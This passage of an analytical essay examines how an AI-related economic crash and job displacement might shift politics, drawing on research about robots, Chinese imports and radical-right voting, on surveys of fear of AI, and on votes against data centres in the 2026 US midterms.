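If shareholders bore most of the losses, an AI crash would probably look more like the crash of 2000. The people who lost most would be fairly wealthy, and few of them would lose their homes. Hungarian borrowers turned to Jobbik because their monthly payments had risen, whereas a fall in Nvidia's shares would not raise the payments on an ordinary mortgage. Bonds and private credit also finance data centres now, but when telephone companies' debt went bad in the 2000 crash, it did not cause a banking crisis.

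If losses among funds and insurers spread to banks, the comparison with 2000 would no longer hold, and the political pattern in *Going to Extremes* would apply more directly. It would then be reasonable to expect larger far-right parties, weaker governments and more demonstrations in rich countries for at least five years.

A government rescue could also produce politics like that after 2008, even without a full banking crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters punish governments after banking crises partly because they see the crises as avoidable and resent bailouts. Rescuing AI companies or the funds that lent to them would mean spending public money on some of the world's richest firms and investors. People who believed those companies were trying to replace them might be even less forgiving than they were towards the banks. Letting the firms fail would avoid that resentment but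 risk a deeper recession.

None of these earlier crashes combined a technology bust with large-scale displacement of office workers. In 2003, an unemployed programmer could reasonably expect software companies to start hiring again. If AI can do much of that work by the time of a crash, the jobs might not return when the economy recovers, and the political effects might not fade within five to ten years as they did before.

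## How voters reacted to robots and import competition

Unlike a banking crisis, which hurts most of a country at once, robots and import competition hurt some workers and places far more than others. Economists have used those differences to measure how losing work changes votes. In western Europe, the people and regions most exposed to industrial robots moved towards the radical right (roughly the same parties as the "far right"). American counties exposed to robots or Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans. The shifts were mostly between one and four percentage points.

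### How the studies measure exposure

A worker who loses a factory job may not know whether the cause was a robot, a Chinese competitor or a bad manager. Researchers therefore don't rely on what workers tell them, and calculate how exposed each region was instead:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (robots the industry added per thousand workers)

The job shares come from before the robots arrived, because later shares would already reflect the lost jobs.

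Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's carmakers install 10 extra robots for every thousand workers, and no other industry installs any.

| | Car-making region | Tourist region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs in car-making | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| Exposure (extra robots per thousand workers) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Rise in a party's vote | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |

The car-making region has 1.8 more robots per thousand workers than the tourist region, and the party's vote rose by 1.8 points more there. Each extra robot per thousand workers therefore goes with one extra point of increase in the party's vote. At that rate, robots account for only 0.2 points of the rise in the tourist region. Both regions also saw the other 3 points of the rise, which the method can't explain.

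A boom in car sales could also distort the result. Carmakers buy more robots in good years, when contented voters may stay with the established parties, which would hide some of the robots' effect. Researchers therefore use the number of robots that the same industry installed in other countries as an instrument, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil. German carmakers buy robots because the machines have become better or cheaper, not because of politics in Turin. Researchers then use only the part of Italian robot adoption that foreign adoption predicts. The result would still be distorted if something else, such as a worldwide slump in car sales, hit the industry everywhere.

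### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, applied this method to 83 elections in 14 western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They measured how many robots each region's industries had added in the two years before an election. Where this exposure was one standard deviation higher, the radical right's share of the vote was 1.8 percentage points higher, a large difference for parties that averaged 5.7 percent. Without the instrument, the estimate is about 0.8 points.

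In a region with 100,000 voters, 1.8 points is 1,800 votes. The difference in exposure behind those votes is only about 22 robots per 100,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in the United States eliminated about six jobs in its local area, so 22 robots would eliminate roughly 130. Even if all 130 workers switched to the radical right, they would account for less than a tenth of the extra votes.

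The rest could have come from relatives, from workers who feared they would be next, or from young people who could no longer get factory jobs. A region that installs many robots in two years has usually been installing them for longer, so the estimate may include the effect of earlier robots. The estimate may also be too high.

Votes can shift even if total employment doesn't fall. Anelli and colleagues cite research which found that new service jobs in Germany made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated, but factories hired fewer new workers. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI now seem to be in a similar position.

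Regional averages hide differences between people in the same region, so the researchers also estimated each person's exposure to robots. They used data from the early 1990s to predict which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would once have held. Current jobs would have been misleading, because someone who lost a job at a car plant and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe from robots. The researchers scored the predicted jobs by how easily machines could do them, and multiplied the result by the growth in the country's stock of robots.

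*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) applied this measure to voters in 13 countries. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. Average support was about 5%. The more exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

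The main weakness of the personal measure is that it depends heavily on education, age and sex. Men without degrees may like the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In the 2019 paper, adjusting for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. The 2021 paper also adjusts for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status, and the link remains. These adjustments may remove part of the true effect, since losing work can change people's values.

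### Robots, Chinese imports and American elections

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared how the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 American counties with how many robots local industries had added between 2011 and 2015. In their preferred estimate, each extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 percentage points to Donald Trump's share. Exposure in the average county rose by 0.82 robots per thousand workers, which implies a gain of 1.1 points. The average county swung to the Republicans by 5.9 points, so robots would explain a little under a fifth of the swing.

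A shift of one percentage point was enough to matter in the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by a combined 77,744 votes, so about 39,000 of his voters across those states could have reversed the result by switching to Hillary Clinton. Frey and colleagues calculate that she would have won all three states, and the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown by 95 percent less.

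That conclusion is fragile. Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point in the calculation. Comparing counties within the same state, without an instrumental variable, gives an effect less than half as large. With an effect that size, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton, and Trump would still have become president.

The foreign instrument is also weak here, because robot adoption in Europe barely predicts American counties' exposure once the researchers adjust for all their control variables. Their preferred estimate therefore combines American robot adoption with each county's mix of industries in 1980. Using the 1980 mix avoids distortions from recent local hiring, but the estimate could still be distorted by a shock that hit an entire American industry.

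Chinese competition is a useful comparison because it also eliminated factory jobs but had a visible foreign source. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured exposure in the same way, but used import growth instead of robots. They counted only the growth caused by changes in China, such as more productive factories, and excluded growth caused by changes in American demand.

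Across 3,107 counties, between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about 1 percentage point more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition than in one at the 25th. The import boom was largely over by 2010, so its political effect outlasted it by at least six years.

The effect on Congress looks much bigger. By 2016, the more exposed districts were 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, although the margin of error just includes zero. But exposure hardly changed the Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote, because they gained votes in competitive districts, where a few more could win the seat, while the Democrats gained votes in districts that weren't close.

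The same shock also pushed different voters in opposite directions. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while other exposed counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats did worse in both. Campaign donations also grew faster in exposed districts, by about 35 percent among left-wing donors and 23 percent among right-wing donors, with no clear change among moderates. This polarisation may matter more for stability than the extra point for one party, because it leaves fewer politicians willing to compromise.

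Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They acknowledge that another team found that trade with China hurt Republican presidential candidates in elections from 1992 to 2008. *You Autor Know*, a critique from AEI, an American free-market think tank, argues that fixing problems in the original research on Chinese imports usually cuts the estimated effect by more than half. If imports destroyed fewer jobs than economists first thought, they are a less convincing explanation for the change in votes.

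Autor and colleagues also calculate that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much. The election was so close that a shift of one percentage point could have changed the winner, so robots and imports could both have been decisive.

### Why many of them turned right

Anelli and colleagues find that Europeans exposed to robots moved away from both the mainstream left and the free-market right and towards radical-right parties, with no clear gain for left-wing parties that oppose free trade. This is surprising because people in jobs at risk of automation are more likely than others to want the government to reduce inequality, and radical-right parties often don't promise much redistribution.

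One explanation is that these voters do want their income back but doubt the left can deliver it. Governments had less money to offer after 2008, and the main parties' economic programmes had grown more alike. Radical-right parties, meanwhile, promised to protect jobs with tariffs and, in some cases, taxes on companies that use robots.

The decline of unions may have made this worse, because unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), which covers 15 western European countries, finds that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, though this doesn't by itself show how former members voted. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of unions is part of the reason the reaction was right-wing.

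Other researchers emphasise status. A skilled machinist who ends up packing boxes may get benefits that replace some of the lost pay, but no longer has a trade that neighbours respect. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that less educated men felt their social standing had fallen between the late 1980s and 2014. People who rated their own standing lower were more likely to support the radical right, which promises to restore a past in which these men had secure jobs and authority at home.

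Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) supports this explanation. Using surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies, Kurer concludes that support for right-wing populists comes from a sense of relative decline, not from poverty. This could help explain why the extra votes in Europe outnumber the lost jobs by so much, since a clerk or machine operator can keep a job and still feel that it has lost status.

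Voters' reactions also depend on what they blame for job losses. Politicians can campaign more easily against immigrants or foreign factories than against robots, and Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people often respond to job losses by favouring import barriers, even when technology is the cause. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

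However, Americans were aware of automation. In a 2014 survey of people aged 25 to 54 without jobs, 35 percent gave technology as a reason they weren't working, and 32 percent gave jobs moving overseas. People can know they lost their jobs to machines and still vote for a candidate who talks about China, especially if no candidate has a plan for dealing with automation.

All three explanations are compatible, and existing studies can't measure how much each contributes. However, the explanations have different implications for policy. Generous benefits should keep people from turning to the radical right if they mainly want their income back, but may achieve little if they mainly want their status back.

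### Whether welfare spending softened the reaction

*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019), by the political scientist Jane Gingrich, examines whether government policy changed how voters reacted to automation. In *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, cites Gingrich and Kurer as evidence that benefits and income transfers have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populists. Jacobs argues that a payment can't replace the purpose, company and standing that people get from work.

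This seems to conflict with Fetzer's finding that British benefit cuts increased support for UKIP. Both findings could be true, since losing a benefit may anger people more than receiving one reassures them. Voters can also easily tell whom to blame for a cut, but few credit politicians for unemployment insurance that has existed for decades.

The effect of welfare is also hard to isolate by comparing countries, because western Europe has only about fifteen rich countries and the generous ones differ in other ways. Sweden and Denmark, for example, have proportional electoral systems, which make it much easier for a radical-right party to win seats than it is in Britain. This could make generous welfare look ineffective even if it helped. The evidence that welfare doesn't soften the reaction is therefore weaker than the evidence that exposure changes votes.

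Benefits may also prevent violence. The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker in English parishes with more generous poor relief. Displaced workers with enough to live on might still vote for a radical party but have less reason to riot.

In the Bocconi University article, Colantone is fairly optimistic that governments can pay to support the people and regions that lose out. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but companies that adopt robots tend to be successful, so governments can tax them to fund this support. The same would apply to AI if it made companies more profitable, but not if the boom ended in a crash.

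### How well the results carry over to AI

Robots mainly displaced men without degrees in manufacturing regions. If researchers calculated exposure to AI with the same formula, places like London and New York would have many of the highest scores, and a car-making town would score fairly low. The results for robots should therefore apply best to clerks and call-centre staff, many of whom don't have degrees and live in smaller cities.

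The votes of graduates in large cities are harder to predict. They have rarely supported the radical right, so those who lose out to AI might choose a left-wing, green or new party. Earlier waves of technology usually helped graduates. Aina Gallego and colleagues found that educated workers in British industries that used many computers became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. If AI harmed such workers instead, established parties could lose some of their most contented voters.

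Where they live also affects how much their votes would matter. Big American cities are mostly safe for the Democrats, so a swing of a few points in Manhattan would not change the result of a presidential election. Dutch parties win seats in proportion to their national vote, so the same swing in Amsterdam would count as much as one anywhere else in the country.

So far, the radical right has not tried to win these voters by warning about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages about AI and work. Radical-right politicians mostly described AI as an opportunity, as conservatives and liberals did. The radical left was most in favour of restricting it.

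Politicians of all kinds rarely offered to compensate people who lose out. Of their proposed responses to AI, 55 percent involved investment or encouraging adoption, 22 percent regulation, 21 percent training and 2 percent compensation.

This makes a left-wing reaction to AI more likely than it was to robots, but only slightly. Less than 1 percent of the speeches were about AI and work, so parties have plenty of time to change their positions. The radical right gained votes because of robots while saying little about them. It could do so again by blaming immigrants or the establishment for losses that AI caused.

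The size of the reaction is even harder to predict. If each robot eliminates about six jobs, adding one robot per thousand workers eliminates 0.6 percent of local jobs. Frey and colleagues associate that increase with a 1.3-point gain for Trump, or roughly 2 points for every 1 percent of jobs lost. If AI displaced 4 percent of workers in some cities and hardly any elsewhere, the same ratio would imply a difference of about 9 points between those cities and the rest of the country. That would transform most countries' politics, but no one has tested the ratio on losses that large. The method also can't predict what would happen if AI displaced workers equally in every region, because it measures only differences between places.

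All of these studies measure support for parties and candidates, or related behaviour such as donations, rather than riots, political violence or the breakdown of government. They are good evidence that losing work to machines can lead to anti-establishment votes, the second step on the scale of instability, but they can't show whether it leads any further.

### Elite overproduction

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, makes the best-known argument that displaced professionals would be more dangerous than displaced factory workers. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for a society producing more people who expect wealth, power or prestige than it has positions for. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" and turn against the system, often by leading poorer people who have their own grievances.

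A small fall in hiring caused by AI could greatly increase the number of disappointed graduates, even if the total number of graduates stays the same. Suppose that 100 people a year train for 80 good jobs in law, so 20 are disappointed. If AI cuts the number of jobs by a tenth, to 72, then 28 people are disappointed, an increase of 40 percent.

The idea is plausible partly because lawyers, journalists and managers know how to write a manifesto, raise money and run a campaign. Robespierre and Lenin both trained as lawyers. In 2010, Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. The large American protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 seemed to confirm his prediction.

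But one successful forecast is weak support for a theory, especially when a pandemic and a police killing helped set off the events of 2020. The historical examples are also less persuasive than they look, because revolutionary leaders were often well educated, but so were most politicians who governed peacefully.

South Korea does not fit Turchin's theory neatly. About 70 percent of its young adults have degrees, one of the highest shares in the world, and many struggle to find jobs that match their qualifications. Large crowds have helped force two presidents from office since 2016, but the protests were overwhelmingly peaceful and were followed by impeachment and a court ruling.

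It is also unclear who counts as elite. Well over a third of American adults have a university degree, and most of them never expected to hold power. A 24-year-old who can't find a programming job is disappointed, but is hardly competing for political power. The research on robots also doesn't support the idea that education makes people more likely to rebel, since the voters who moved towards the radical right were mostly less educated.

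Even in Turchin's model, frustrated elites alone are not enough to destabilise a country. The model multiplies the hardship of ordinary people, competition among elites and the financial weakness of the state, so if any of them is close to zero, the predicted instability is too. A country with many unemployed lawyers could therefore remain stable as long as most other people were doing well and the government could pay its bills.

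## How the public has reacted to AI

The political reaction to AI has begun before most people have noticed any effect on their own jobs, whereas robots changed how people voted after they had taken over factory work. People who expect AI to replace workers trust democracy less, and American voters have blocked data centres in dozens of towns. But those voters were mostly angry about electricity bills and land, and protests over jobs have been small.

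### Fear of replacement and trust in democracy

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, people generally thought that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers adjusted for their politics, attitudes to technology and social background.

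The survey dates from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like today's AI, so the link it shows can't be a reaction to recent layoffs. It also can't show how strong the link is now. Nor can it show which attitude came first, since people who already distrust the government may also expect the worst from AI.

In experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States, some participants read a scenario in which AI replaces human labour, and others read one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement then reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference.

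It's harder to say what that difference means outside an experiment. The researchers compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so the difference may come as much from the hopeful text raising trust as from the gloomy one lowering it. Participants answered just after reading, and the effect may have worn off within hours. A statistically reliable effect can also be small, because an experiment with about 600 people in each group can detect a difference of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

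Fear of replacement seems to make people less willing to take part in politics, while protest movements and new parties need people who are angry enough to act. This withdrawal belongs to the lowest step on the scale of instability, falling trust, and might even make the next steps less likely. It could also leave people open to someone who promises to sweep the system away, but the experiments did not test this.

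According to LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), the belief that AI replaces workers is particularly common in economically developed countries. Granulo suggests that governments could change this belief by telling people that AI's future can be decided democratically. But if one short text can change people's trust in democracy, a year of headlines about layoffs probably can too.

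### What people would lose with their jobs

In June and July 2026, Jacobs and the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

Jacobs asked workers how much they valued different parts of their job, such as pay, learning new skills and meeting people, and sorted the workers by what they rated highest.

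| What people value most | All four countries | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself (purpose, learning, contributing to society) | 33 percent | 34 percent | 30 percent |
| Pay and benefits | 26 percent | 38 percent | 19 percent |
| Belonging and company | 23 percent | 18 percent | 28 percent |
| Status and recognition | 17 percent | 11 percent | 22 percent |

These figures understate people's interest in money. About a third of the workers in the table gave their top score to more than one group of items. Jacobs placed each of them in whichever of their tied groups fewer people had given the top score, which was never pay. Someone who called both pay and purpose "very important" therefore counts as valuing purpose. Jacobs did this to make the comparison with pay-driven workers a harder test, and found similar results without the tie-breaking.

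Jacobs then offered workers a guaranteed income if they left their job, starting at 60 percent of their current pay and rising in steps to 120 percent. A fifth refused every offer. The share was lower in the rich countries, at 16 percent in Britain and 18 percent in both the United States and Denmark. It was 29 percent in India, but respondents there were surveyed online and 77 percent had degrees. Among people who valued the work itself, 23 percent refused, compared with 14 percent of those who worked mainly for the pay.

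Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but is unlikely to be enough, which is probably true for the fifth of workers who refused. But about three-quarters said they would leave their jobs for their full current pay, and slightly more than half would leave for 80 percent of it. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that enough money would satisfy most people, though ordinary unemployment benefits pay far less than that.

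The offer was also hypothetical, and choosing to leave a job is different from losing one. A worker who would happily retire on 80 percent of their pay might still be furious if their employer replaced them with software, even if they received that same 80 percent.

### Pessimism about AI and the "rigged" system

In Jacobs's survey, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. The people who expected to lose their jobs were not the angriest, which suggests that personal fear does not lead directly to political anger.

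Jacobs asked about 1,500 British workers whether the economic and political system is "rigged" to serve the rich and powerful. Workers who thought AI would harm jobs across their industry were more likely to agree, but those who thought it would replace their own job were not. The link with industry-wide pessimism was modest. Someone one standard deviation more pessimistic about their industry scored between 0.15 and 0.30 standard deviations higher on the "rigged" question, depending on what they valued about work.

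Many people who expect AI to take over their job apparently expect to find another. Among workers who expected to be replaced, about half of those who valued something other than pay still thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with only 23 percent of those driven by pay. Distrust seems to go with the expectation of having no other work to turn to, which also distinguished the Swing rioters from labourers near factory towns.

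Jacobs reports that people who value work for more than money react most intensely when they expect AI to damage their industry. This pattern appears in their views of AI's effect on politics, but not clearly in their answers to the "rigged" question, where the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Jacobs stresses that all of this is correlation. People who already think the system is rigged may assume that AI will be one more way for the rich to cheat them.

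The pessimists were also no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Among people who valued the work itself, those who expected AI to harm their industry were less likely to do so. British pessimists tended to favour more redistribution instead. White-collar workers who expected AI to replace their own job did too, but manual workers with the same expectation did not. In western Europe, by contrast, voters exposed to robots moved to the radical right. These findings on AI fit the suggestion that graduates who lose out to it might turn left, but voting intentions could change once people lose their jobs.

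### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

The clearest political reaction to AI so far came in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required extra review of large industrial projects.

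In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) counts 46 wins in 47 contests for the side that wanted restrictions. Lundry's count differs from Bonatesta's partly because it includes seven pauses on construction in Maine rather than three. In the median contest, the side that wanted restrictions got about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone the land, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

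Politicians who had supported data centres lost too. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas*). The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*).

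Yet when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked Americans what had driven their vote, AI came last. Only 1 percent named it, according to Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, who spoke at a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

Pre-election polls support that low figure. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 4 percent put it first or second, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, fewer than 4 percent mentioned AI.

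An NBC exit poll that Stanciuc reports asked a different question and got a result that seems to contradict this. In that poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres had played a major or crucial part in how they voted for Congress. A voter can count several factors as major while having only one main reason. Many people also say yes when a pollster names a topic and asks whether it matters, including some who would never have brought it up.

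The 1 percent and the 40 out of 41 are compatible for a similar reason. In a ballot measure, people vote on one project or rule and don't have to weigh it against anything else. A Republican can vote to ban data centres and still vote for a Republican governor. Someone worried about a $300 electricity bill may vote against a data centre for that reason, then tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. NBC also found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a data centre in their own community, so it is no surprise when a town expecting a data centre votes against it by a landslide.

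Few Americans faced that choice, either. Lundry counts roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures, while more than 100 million people voted in the 2022 midterms. Local measures can matter a lot in the towns that vote on them but have little effect on a national poll.

The Democrats gained at least 262 seats in state legislatures, which suggests a broad swing against the Republicans and makes it hard to credit data centres with the party's victories. Stanford's Nathaniel Persily, another participant in the webinar, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little on the issue in places that restricted data centres. The issue had not divided national politics along party lines by then either. In PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, the journalist Clara Ence Morse says that neither party has yet settled on a position on AI.

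### Bills, land and jobs

Most of the reported complaints were about the effects of the data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the local grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds the loss of local control.

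The scale of some projects makes these worries easy to understand. Meta's data centre in Piqua could use up to 1.4 gigawatts, about as much electricity as a million American homes. If a utility has to build new power lines and generators for a customer that large, it may spread some of the cost across everyone's bills.

The rules that voters passed mostly deal with these problems. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Elsewhere in the state, Grove City now requires a public vote on developments above certain limits for land, electricity or water, and Perry requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the town financial guarantees. None of the measures in Bonatesta's summary deals with layoffs or automation. Blocking a data centre doesn't protect a town's accountants from automation, because the same AI can run on computers outside the town.

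Some of the anger was about fairness. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said people in rural counties saw the same officials closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". That grievance resembles the resentment of bank bailouts after 2008, and it can arise without job losses.

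Some of the public's unease was still about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that young union members in Michigan were afraid of training for careers that AI might eliminate. He thought voters were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Persily argued that AI executives' warnings about job losses had made people more anxious, and that this anxiety affected how the public saw data centres.

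Some evidence supports Persily's view. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some worried about surveillance. Lundry also found that the side that wanted restrictions averaged 76 percent in measures that used the words "data center" and 64 percent in the nine that didn't. Without Harwood, that gap shrinks from 12 points to about 7. The rest may be due to other differences between the measures, but it could mean that people dislike what data centres stand for as well as what they do to the neighbourhood.

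Data centres are also one of the few parts of AI that people can vote on, whereas an insurance clerk cannot vote on whether the company buys software that reads claims. National politicians have already connected data centres with job losses. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres.

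People probably voted mainly over bills and land, with fear for jobs making the results more lopsided. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. If so, the results are poor evidence of how people would react to mass layoffs. But they do show how quickly people can organise against AI when they have a nearby target and a legal way to stop it.

The midterms barely reach the second step on the scale of instability. Voters removed some officials, but mostly by choosing the other established party, and politicians moved towards public opinion before the election. In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop issuing data centre permits, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium.

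The political reaction could still help cause an economic shock. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. Two days after the vote, AI shares fell sharply, partly because investors feared slower construction. Companies that can't build the data centres they promised may miss the revenue their shareholders expect, which makes the disappointment trigger more likely. Scarcer computing power would also make AI more expensive and could slow the replacement of workers, much as Citadel Securities argued.

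### How politicians talk about AI and work

While local voters were turning against data centres, most national politicians still spoke of AI as good for workers. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify the speeches in their study of 33 parliaments. The model and a human coder agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

Speeches about AI and work are still rare, but they roughly tripled as a share of all speeches between 2023 and early 2026, from about 0.2 percent to nearly 0.6 percent. Over that period, speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of the total, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent.

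The parties disagree most about whether AI is a threat. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Of those from liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, between 80 and 86 percent described it as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Politicians in Spain, Belgium and Italy were among the most worried, and those in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States among the most hopeful.

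Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year. A government that has spent years praising AI will find it hard to blame others if layoffs follow. Its opponents, who have been more critical, could benefit.

These parliamentary speeches were largely about investment and adoption, whereas most of the Europeans in Granulo and colleagues' analysis lived in countries where people mainly expected AI to destroy jobs. A new party could take up an issue that worries voters and that the main parties neglect. But the main parties may neglect this one simply because few voters treat AI as a priority. The speeches also end in April 2026, before Abbott and other American politicians became tougher on data centres.

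### Strikes, protests and attacks

People have also acted outside elections. The table gives prominent cases from January 2025 to April 2026 and is not a complete count.

| When and where | What happened | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2025, United States | Video game performers ended a strike of nearly 11 months | AI copies of their voices and movements |
| July 2025, Germany | TikTok's content moderators in Berlin went on strike | Plans to replace about 150 staff with AI and contractors |
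| August 2025, India | Technology workers' unions protested against 12,000 job cuts at Tata Consultancy Services | Layoffs, which the company said were not due to AI |
| September 2025, Britain and United States | Activists went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AI as a danger to humanity |
| December 2025, Britain | Members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in favour of refusing digital scans, in a non-binding ballot | AI copies of performers |
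| January 2026, South Korea | Hyundai's union said it would allow no humanoid robots into factories without its agreement | Replacement by robots |
| February 2026, Britain | A few hundred people marched past AI companies' offices in London | Several, including jobs and safety |
| April 2026, United States | Someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note reading "No data centers" | A local data centre |
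| April 2026, United States | A man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | AI as a danger to humanity, according to prosecutors |

The disputes about jobs were peaceful, mostly went through unions, and brought some results. The video game performers won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves, and Hyundai's workers objected before the robots had arrived. Handloom weavers and Luddites had no such legal way to bargain. But most office workers in rich countries don't belong to a union, so the people most exposed to AI often can't bargain this way either.

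None of these protests was large enough to threaten a government. When France's unions marched against pension reform on 5 December 2019, the interior ministry counted about 800,000 people. The London march was tiny by comparison. Protests against AI could grow quickly, though, because AI could come to affect every worker at once, as a pension reform does.

The two attacks in April 2026 count as political violence, the fourth step on the scale. Nobody was hurt, and neither attack seems to have been about unemployment. The Indianapolis councillor targeted in one attack had supported a data centre in the district. Prosecutors say the man arrested for the other, on Altman's home, had written about AI wiping out humanity. That fear has little to do with the economy and could lead to violence even in a country with full employment.

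Other incidents are harder to classify. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set fire to several of Waymo's driverless taxis during protests against immigration raids. The cars may have been targeted as symbols of powerful technology companies, or just because they were expensive and easy to burn. The fires would count towards Barrett and colleagues' index of unrest whatever the motive.

The steps on the scale describe kinds of events, not how many people take part, so one person with a firebomb can reach the fourth step in an otherwise calm country. Violence becomes a danger to the state when many people join in, or when a party or part of the government protects the attackers. Even a few attacks can do political harm if they make local officials afraid to vote as they think best on the next data centre.

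## Forecasts of how severe and lasting the harm would be

Public fear of AI draws partly on forecasts, which for the United States around 2030 range from almost no extra unemployment to an unemployment rate of 20 percent. Most of the economists in a detailed 2026 survey expect something near the low end. Forecasters disagree partly about how capable AI will become, but also about how quickly employers will use it and whether the people it displaces will find other work.

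### What the forecasters expect

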